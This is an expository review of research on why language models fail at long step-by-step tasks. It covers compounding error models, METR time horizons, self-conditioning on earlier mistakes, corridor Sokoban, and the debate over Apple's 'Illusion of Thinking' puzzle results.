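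GPT-4o solved 78% of problems at depth 10. With constant step accuracy, it should have solved 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50. In fact it solved 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Guo and colleagues account for this with an error rate that rises with each step d:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L

Here ε₀ is the basic error rate, and γ/L is the amount that each further step adds to it. Adding up the error rates over m steps gives an upper limit on the chance of making no mistake:

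P(m) ≤ exp(−ε₀m − γm(m + 1) / 2L)

The second term in the exponent grows with the square of the number of steps, so accuracy falls faster than an exponential would. For GPT-4o, ε₀ is 2% and each step adds 0.1 percentage points, which makes the error rate 3% at step 10 and 7% at step 50. The formula gives an accuracy of 77% at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and 10% at depth 50. Its close match to the results is expected, because the researchers estimated the error rates from those results rather than measuring them directly.

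The formula puts GPT-4o's 50% depth at about 22 swaps. Across the 12 models it ranges from 19 for Qwen2.5 7B to 31 for o3-mini, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 and o3 at 29. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their figures are minimums.

Longer rows may explain part of the steepening. Any order of eight items can be reached from any other in at most 28 swaps, so every problem that needs more than 28 has 12 or 16 items. If each swap is harder to get right in a longer row, the error rate per swap would rise with depth even if it stayed constant within each problem.

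Guo and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text. As the chain of thought gets longer, attention spreads over more of it, and the model retrieves the current state less precisely. In five open models, attention spread out more with each step, and accuracy was lower when the spread was greater (correlations of −0.68 to −0.74). But spread and accuracy both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The researchers calculate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in error rate that their model of the decline requires. They also derive a limit on how much information attention can carry, which is roughly 18,000 bits for GPT-4o. Specifying the order of 16 items takes only 44 bits, so this limit does not explain the model's errors.

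The main evidence for a ceiling comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the ideal length and raised its accuracy on problems deeper than 20 swaps by only 0.9 percentage points. Asking models to reason for longer helped about as little. Telling them the ideal number of swaps added 3.6 to 6.9 points. Giving them an exact solver raised accuracy on these deeper problems from 17–42% to 76–94%, and the remaining failures come from passing the problem to the solver and the answer back. These solver results are a good reason to use one, but they are weak evidence of how far models could improve without it.

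Results from one small model are weak evidence for a limit on all models, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they would need larger models and more data to distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of training. DeepSeek-R1's 50% depth in the swapping puzzle is 29, but it completed over 100 steps in the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, failed within four steps on that test when it had to answer without reasoning. The two models share an architecture, so the difference between them must come from training and written reasoning.

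GPT-5's 2,100 steps on the running total are about 70 times the highest figure in the swapping puzzle. The two results are compatible because a running total is a single number, whereas the puzzle requires a model to track up to 16 items. The range of 19 to 31 steps may be accurate for these models on this puzzle, but it is not a general limit on exact step-by-step work. None of the 12 models dates from 2026.

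### A half-life in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. It gives agents software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and pays people to do most of the same tasks. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The agents have tools and can see the results of their actions, whereas the models in the swapping puzzle could see the results of theirs only with the solver.

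These lengths cannot be converted into numbers of steps at a fixed rate, and they do not measure how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also does not count repetition as length. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. People could also divide up a long sum, so GPT-5's 2,100 steps would not make a long task by this definition. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

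Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the compounding rule with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two, since a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work becomes a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured 80% and 50% horizons of 15 and 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise.

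People did not fit the formula so well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% chance of completing a 12-hour task. Their actual success rate at that length was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may be an average over people of different ability.

In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) had fitted the same data with a Weibull distribution, whose extra parameter, k, describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and declines when k is below 1. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord) reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 for most AI agents, and that it was 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for success on tasks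 shorter or longer than the 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times as long | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Newer models have longer horizons than older ones but similar values of k, so their failure rates have fallen by a similar proportion throughout the task.

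The shape of the curve matters most for users who need high reliability. If an agent's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes with a constant failure rate, but about 37 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. The data are insufficient to determine which curve is right, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

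The failure rate can decline even if agents don't get steadier as they work. Ord had already noted in 2025 that averaging over tasks produces the same pattern if some are easier per minute than others. METR reports that GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every run, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of tasks, rather than two thirds. The 50% figure therefore depends more on which tasks GPT-5 can do than on chance errors along the way.

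This supports treating human time as a rating of difficulty, as *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests. Bradley–Terry scores rate players, as chess ratings do, and a player's chance of winning is their score divided by the sum of both players' scores. An agent with a score of one hour would have a one in three chance of completing a two-hour task and a 9% chance of completing a ten-hour task. This model fits METR's data about as well as the constant failure rate does, without assuming that a task is a chain of subtasks.

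Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a human either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, although a constant failure rate per minute would make the 30-minute tasks clearly harder. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

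### How long METR's horizons have become

Horizons have grown quickly. On the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, the 50% horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days from 2023 on. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were hard enough to test the model. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

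The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon, because the exact lengths also depend on the analysis. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

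METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) assesses models on tasks that would take people far longer than METR's earlier ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results may have little to do with the number of steps, since a short task can also require good judgment.

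## Do models fail at finding the plan or at carrying it out?

A model that fails a maze may have picked a bad route, or it may have picked a good one and lost its place along the way. The wrong answer can look the same in both cases. Researchers can tell the two failures apart by giving the model the whole plan and asking it only to carry it out, as Choukrani and colleagues did in their unlocking test. A model that still goes wrong has failed at execution, because it didn't have to find the plan.

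Models fail such tests, including some that get almost every individual step right, so execution errors alone can lower success rates as tasks get longer. The three main studies in this section don't show whether models are good at finding plans, because they never require a model to discover a plan or undo a choice. A model could do well on all three and still be unable to work out which key to fetch.

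### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues first released their experiments in September 2025 and presented them at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in April 2026. They reduced execution to looking up numbers and adding them. The model starts with a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word and must reply with the total so far. If "river" stands for 12 and "stone" for −30, the correct replies to these two words are 12 and −18. The words serve as the plan, since they determine what the model looks up and in what order, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires.

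The main experiment covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The models had to reply with only the total, with no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant step accuracy of 95.5% would get through 15 turns without a mistake in half of its runs.

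Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones. This is surprising because the task requires no knowledge beyond the dictionary, and most of the smaller models could already do a single step. Majority voting over many attempts by one model helped only a little, so the larger models' advantage doesn't seem to come just from averaging out random errors.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, they did better than on the full task, but their accuracy still slowly declined. The hard part is apparently keeping a record up to date while doing something else.

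Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, found a similar gap when one prompt contained all the updates. Their problems give three people some points, list gains, losses and transfers, and ask for one person's final score. Across 18 models, accuracy was 84.9% on single-step arithmetic but 31.7% after three to seven updates, when the models had to answer immediately. Accuracy on the same problems rose to 88.0% when the prompt asked for written steps and left room for them. The 31.7% figure partly reflects the strict format, which allowed only 16 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none of the 60 problems under this limit and all 60 with written steps. On longer problems, the limit cut off all of its answers.

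### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

The models in the running-total task also became less accurate over successive turns. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes. The conversation gets longer, which might make the relevant parts harder to find, and it fills up with the model's own mistakes.

To separate these causes, the researchers wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make later turns wrong. For example, a model that had replied 13 to "river" would be right to reply −17 to "stone".

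Both causes mattered. Even with a history free of errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Length affected larger models less, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. But accuracy fell as the researchers planted more errors in the history, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when the history contains its own earlier ones.

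They suggest that the models produce the most likely continuation of the text, which after many wrong totals is another wrong total. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains solved examples, because the model follows their pattern. Here the pattern is one of errors, and a larger model may be even better at following it.

A mistake can also do lasting damage without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a long list of records and number each one, without written reasoning. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one of its numbers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each later step would still be correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule, because it adds one to the previous number. When Serval put a reminder of the true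 count before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

Serval's counter also failed in every run when a block of irrelevant text came before each record, although the model processed the records themselves about as well as before. This is a small study of one model, but it suggests that a model can lose track of its progress while the rest of its work looks normal.

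Limiting how much of the past a model sees helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only the most recent turns, but their task suits this approach unusually well because the latest total is all the model needs from the past. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the opposite for agents on business decision tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with a compressed one. Padding the history with extra text did not make the decline steeper. Trimming would also hurt an agent in the four rooms if it removed the note that the agent had picked up the key.

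Correcting the history can also backfire if the agent's mistake has already changed something outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue in a weekly schedule, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With the history unedited, the new model got 50% of the next few entries right. The share fell to 44% when the researchers edited the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan. It rose to 66% with a truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Replacing a wrong total in the running-total task removes the error because the conversation is the only record, but here the error was still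 in the plan, and the new model had to know about it to fix it.

Recent models still struggle to keep track of a system's state. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict how a change to an online service will alter its later responses. Four models that were current in September 2026 scored 54% to 62% when they were given the correct earlier responses, but 23% to 33% when they had to rely on their own predictions. In the second case, they typically made their first error within three calls to the service.

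### Why reasoning models escape

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may weaken a model's tendency to continue the pattern in the conversation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their earlier replies. A model doesn't need those replies because all the earlier words are still in the conversation, and it can add up their values again.

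Asking a model to think step by step did not have this effect. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when they wrote chains of thought, although this test is less reliable because the researchers had to make up the earlier reasoning as well as the earlier answers. Asking models to check their previous total before each reply helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks were so long that the models soon ran out of room. Checking did almost nothing for the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

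Reasoning also greatly increases how much a model can do in one reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The table shows the results for four reasoning models and the error rate that the compounding rule implies for each.

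| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

These lengths are approximate, because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 lists per model. They may also overstate how many dependent steps the models can do, because a model can split a long sum into parts. The dictionary has only 100 words, so each one appears about 22 times in a list of 2,176, and a model could count the repeats and multiply. The researchers therefore added a version in which each word stands for a 2 × 2 table of numbers (a matrix) and the model must multiply the matrices in order. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models managed much longer chains when they wrote out their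 reasoning.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a task without such shortcuts by having gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard method for turning a text into a short code. The model makes 196 calls to simple tools in a fixed order. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model has to carry four large numbers from one call to the next, and a single wrong digit makes the result wrong.

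On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a final code, and 21 of these codes (62%) were correct, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.75% per step. Another 71 runs gave no code because the model went into a loop or stopped early, or because the researchers ended the run during development. The success rate across all 105 runs was 20%. The result proves, as Pai and Xian say, that a model can carry exact information through a long procedure, but the model was far from reliable.

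The errors were failures to keep track of the state. Most often, the model put the four numbers in the wrong order when it passed them on. In seven long runs, it skipped from round 39 to round 48. Success also collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, whereas the Qwen3 models in the running-total task did well without theirs. Moving the same text into an ordinary message did not help, so gpt-oss-120b seems to need both the information in its reasoning and the format it was trained on.

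### When a step needs an older value

A running total involves only one changing number, but the procedures that Panda and colleagues gave to 15 models can require keeping track of several. Each procedure starts by adding two numbers. Every later step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values, and the model must report the last result. The study contains 55,000 of these problems, each with 5 to 95 steps.

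The researchers controlled how far back a step could reach. At the shortest setting, each step combines the latest result with y, so the model has to keep only one changing value. At the longest, it can use any of the last seven results, as well as y. A short example shows the difference:

1. a = x + y
2. b = a − y
3. c = b × a
4. d = c − a

The last step requires the value of a from three steps earlier. A model that uses b instead can subtract correctly and still get the wrong answer.

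Average accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower when steps could use results from up to seven places back than when they used only the latest one. The drop was smaller, from 32.4% to 22.1%, in outputs that showed intermediate values. Few of those outputs came from the strongest models, whose accuracy probably fell the most because it started highest. On the easiest problems, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were correct 98.7% and 96.8% of the time, even though these problems had up to 95 steps. Both scored about 56% on the full set, which adds steps that reach further back, larger numbers, and more multiplication and division.

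Panda and colleagues also classified the first error in each output that showed the model's working. Arithmetic slips were the most common. Errors in state tracking, such as using the wrong value, swapping two values or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest. Using the wrong value accounted for about 15% of first errors when steps needed only the latest result, and for 22% to 26% when they could use earlier ones. The model had usually already written the right value, so it failed to retrieve the value rather than to compute it.

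Some of the apparent arithmetic errors were only rounding. The researchers required each step to be accurate to within 0.1%. When they relaxed this to 1%, the share of steps that Magistral Small completed before its first error rose from 51.7% to 85.1%. In 43.1% of the failures on the longest procedures, the software found no readable answer.

The instructions may have caused some of these problems. They asked the model to show every step but also to output only the final answer. The most accurate model overall, gpt-oss-120b (60%), showed intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs, so we can learn little from the error analysis about how it reached its answers. The study also includes no commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

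### One box in a straight corridor

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back. It is normally hard because one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) removes almost all of this difficulty. Its puzzles are straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. In a corridor with ten open squares, the solution is to move toward the goal eight times.

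The researchers used 20 corridor lengths, from 5 to 100, and rotated each corridor to face all four directions. They tested DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini eight times on each of the 80 maps. Accuracy declined steadily once solutions required more than about 25 moves, and the models almost always failed on the longest corridors. GPT-5-mini did unusually well at a length of about 50, which the researchers tentatively attribute to memorization.

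In Monti and colleagues' corridor test, the player can only move toward the goal or back away from it, and moving back never helps. A longer corridor therefore adds no search, as with the hundred rooms with one-way doors. A corridor of 60 squares differs from one of 40 only in how many times the model has to write the same move. When models do worse in longer corridors, they must be failing to count the squares or to keep track of how many moves they have written. The researchers describe the decline as a fundamental limit on how far ahead the models can plan, but they also think that counting is the main cause.

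Counting a long row of identical symbols is awkward for a language model, because a token can cover several symbols at once. The words in the running-total task are distinct, and each is a separate item. This difference may help explain why GPT-5 could add up more than 2,000 words while its smaller version struggled with a few dozen squares.

Some answers put the player on the goal square, where the box should be. Monti and colleagues take this as evidence that the models ignore the rules of the game. But it could also be a counting error, because the player should stop one square short of the goal and one extra move would put the player on it.

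The models often got stuck in loops, repeating the same move or the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Such answers count as failures, so the limit lowered the scores. The limit probably would not have affected a model that avoided these loops, since correct answers used only about 30 to 50 more tokens for each extra square. A higher limit might have given some models time to escape them, but the study did not test this.

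The marking was also strict, since an answer had to match the shortest solution exactly. A corridor has only one shortest solution, so this rule can't reject an equally good plan, but it treats a model that miscounts by one the same as a model that writes nonsense. Even the researchers' partial score gives zero to any answer that is too long.

The strongest evidence that search is not the problem comes from a version of the test in which a classical planner did the searching. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, using Sokoban rules a person had written in advance. Software checked the description and passed it to the planner, and the model could try again if something went wrong. Accuracy still declined, though more slowly than without the planner. The researchers used only GPT-5-mini in this version because the other models they tried handled the tools badly.

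A planner that receives a correct description of a corridor will solve it at any of these lengths, so the remaining failures must come from the description. Only seven of the 320 attempts led to syntax errors. In most of the other failures, the PDDL was valid but described the wrong corridor, often one that was too short, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle. GPT-5-mini also did much worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, even with the planner. The plan is equally simple in both directions, but a vertical corridor puts each square on a separate line of text, which seems to make the map harder to read.

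In ordinary Sokoban, the player has to work out which pushes are safe before making them, so a failure could come from poor search, poor counting or both. Monti and colleagues cite earlier tests in which o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, solved only 10% to 12% of such puzzles. Giving the same model the same puzzles with and without the solution would show how much search and counting each contribute to the failures.

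## Do reasoning models collapse when puzzles grow?

Researchers at Apple had already made a similar comparison on other puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that reasoning models solve small puzzles well but fail almost every time once a puzzle passes a certain size, even when the prompt contains a method for solving it. They called this an accuracy collapse and took it as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning. The paper drew press coverage and several quick rebuttals, and Apple answered the main ones in a revised version in November 2025.

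Later tests confirm that models from early 2025 fail on these puzzles. But the failures seem to have several causes, and some of the original puzzles had no solution.

### How the puzzles grow

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, moving the largest disk to the third peg, and then moving the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

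In Checker Jumping, n red checkers and n blue ones stand at opposite ends of a row, with one empty square between them, and the two colours have to swap places. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty square or by jumping over one checker of the other colour to reach it. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes n² jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2n slides, for a total of n² + 2n moves, or (n + 1)² − 1. Since the player can't take a move back, one bad choice can make the puzzle unsolvable.

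| n | Tower of Hanoi with n disks | Checker Jumping with n checkers of each colour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 moves | 15 moves |
| 5 | 31 | 35 |
| 8 | 255 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 120 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 168 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 440 |

River Crossing involves n actors, each with an agent, and a boat that holds k people. Everyone has to cross, but an actor may not be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs and a two-seat boat, this takes 11 crossings. The fourth puzzle, Blocks World, involves rearranging stacks of blocks, and the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

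### What Apple found

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The models in each pair share a base, but only one reasons before answering. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size of each puzzle. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and no model had tools. A simulator carried out the moves one by one and accepted any legal solution, not just the shortest.

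On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks.

The reasoning models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, until about the point where accuracy collapsed. Beyond that point their reasoning got shorter, although most attempts were far below the token limit. This drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then needlessly explored wrong ones. It found the correct solution late on medium-sized puzzles and not at all on large ones.

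Most surprisingly, in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes even when the prompt included a solution method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble both finding the steps and carrying them out.

This is a fair conclusion for the Tower of Hanoi, because the method gives the moves directly. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because the method in that prompt tries each possible move in turn and backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it would still have to search, and writing out that search could take far more steps than the solution itself.

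### Why 11 crossings can be harder than 100 moves

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With 10 disks, it often made about 100 correct moves before its first error. Plan length therefore can't explain why it failed River Crossing with three pairs, where its first error typically came around the fourth of the 11 crossings.

The need for search might explain where models fail. The Tower of Hanoi requires no search, because the player can follow a recipe. On every other move, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always going round in the same direction. In between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

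River Crossing with three pairs has no such simple pattern, and solving it requires undoing some progress. After five crossings of a shortest solution, one pair is on the left bank and two pairs are on the right. Someone has to bring the boat back, but if one person returns alone, an actor is left with another agent but not their own. A whole pair has to return, which cuts the number of people across from four to two. A model that always prefers moves toward the goal would get stuck here.

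Shojaee and colleagues doubt that search explains the difference, because an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has a much smaller search space than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi. Three pairs and a boat have at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, while eight disks have 3⁸ = 6,561. The researchers suggest instead that the models saw few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. But the size of the search space matters only if a model searches, and a model that knows the Hanoi recipe doesn't have to. Search and training data may both explain the difference, since a model is more likely to know a recipe that appears often in its training data.

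Some of the errors are also simpler than either explanation suggests. In one attempt with only two pairs, Claude considered sending both actors across first and wrongly decided that this would cause a problem, although both agents would have stayed behind.

### Puzzles with no solution

Apple's original tests included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment from 10 June written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that these puzzles have no solution, so every answer counted as a failure. A two-seat boat can take at most three pairs across, and a three-seat boat at most five. A boat with four or more seats can take any number of pairs across.

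Shojaee and colleagues at Apple accepted this point and dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from the revised paper. They replied that their main finding stands, because most of the models they tested already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists. This is a good answer for those models, but it did not hold for every model of the time.

In July 2025, a team at the Spanish National Research Council repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and 10 attempts at each. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It also had little trouble with a two-seat boat, the size Apple had used for three pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a three-seat boat, and it also struggled with four pairs in a boat that size.

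The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle takes about 200 crossings but no search. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Still, the same model failed on the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi, which isn't much longer, so a long plan can be easy or hard depending on what the model has to keep track of.

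The puzzle with five pairs and three seats may be hard simply because five is the most pairs a three-seat boat can get across, which leaves little room for error. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest instead that it is hard because it lies between small puzzles with obvious solutions and larger ones with many solutions. The part about larger puzzles can't be right, because by their own rule, larger puzzles with three seats have no solution.

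In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) found trouble at the same point when they gave River Crossing puzzles to OpenAI's o4-mini without tools. The model solved only trivial cases. It failed with five pairs and a three-seat boat, and sometimes concluded that a solvable puzzle was "logically impossible". A model that declares a puzzle impossible may therefore be right about six pairs and wrong about five, so a tester has to know which puzzles have solutions.

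Lawsen also objected to the Blocks World test, because the prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves while the simulator accepted any legal solution. A model that followed the instructions may therefore have attempted a much harder problem than the one Apple graded. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the minimum.

### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen's main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000. A 20-disk solution would take over 10 million. Researchers have since completed one, but only by splitting the work among many separate calls to a model. Apple removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from its revised paper.

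But the models failed long before they ran out of space. An 8-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Khan and colleagues point out that the reasoning can use another 10,000 to 20,000, but that still leaves plenty of room. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal move usually came early, at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks.

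Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the token limit, but argues that the models chose to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that it would leave out the rest "to avoid making this too long". On this view, the models can solve the puzzle but incorrectly predict that the answer won't fit within the limit.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give up on a puzzle. They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, all of which fit within the models' limits. A panel of language models then checked the reasoning for statements that the task was too long or too complex to finish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the two main reasoning models in Apple's study, gave up in this way in 73.4% and 66.3% of their failures, and on nearly all of the largest puzzles. The share was much lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5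 (10.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.1%), which mostly tried to solve the puzzle and made mistakes.

These results help explain why reasoning got shorter on Apple's hardest puzzles, but they don't show that the models could have solved those puzzles if they had kept going. Igbinedion and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no statements of giving up. On 7-disk puzzles, a size left out of the training, the model then gave up about half as often. But its accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, probably two puzzles out of 30 instead of one. Accuracy on 5-disk puzzles also rose only slightly, from 76.7% to 83.3%. For this model at least, most of the attempts that ended in giving up would probably have failed in some other way.

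The Spanish team tested the output limit another way, by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks. It also reasoned less per request on puzzles it couldn't solve, although each request needed only a short answer.

The model did worse when two copies of it took turns, with problems starting at 4 disks. In most of these runs, the copies made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Their answers were too short for a lack of space to be the cause. But mistakes could still add up across requests, because a single wrong move anywhere in a run makes it fail.

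### Can small errors produce a sudden collapse?

Khan and colleagues argue that Apple should have compared its results with what the compounding rule predicts. Even a model that gets 99.99% of moves right would complete all 8,191 moves of a 13-disk solution only 44% of the time.

The effect looks sudden because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so squares the success rate. A model that solved 90% of 7-disk puzzles would solve 81% with 8 disks, 66% with 9, 43% with 10, 18% with 11 and 3% with 12, even though it is no worse at any single move.

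DeepSeek-R1's results fit this account. It solved 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles, which implies a step accuracy of about 99.3%. At the same accuracy, it would solve about 3% of 9-disk puzzles and average fewer than one success in 25 attempts. Apple recorded none, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 11%.

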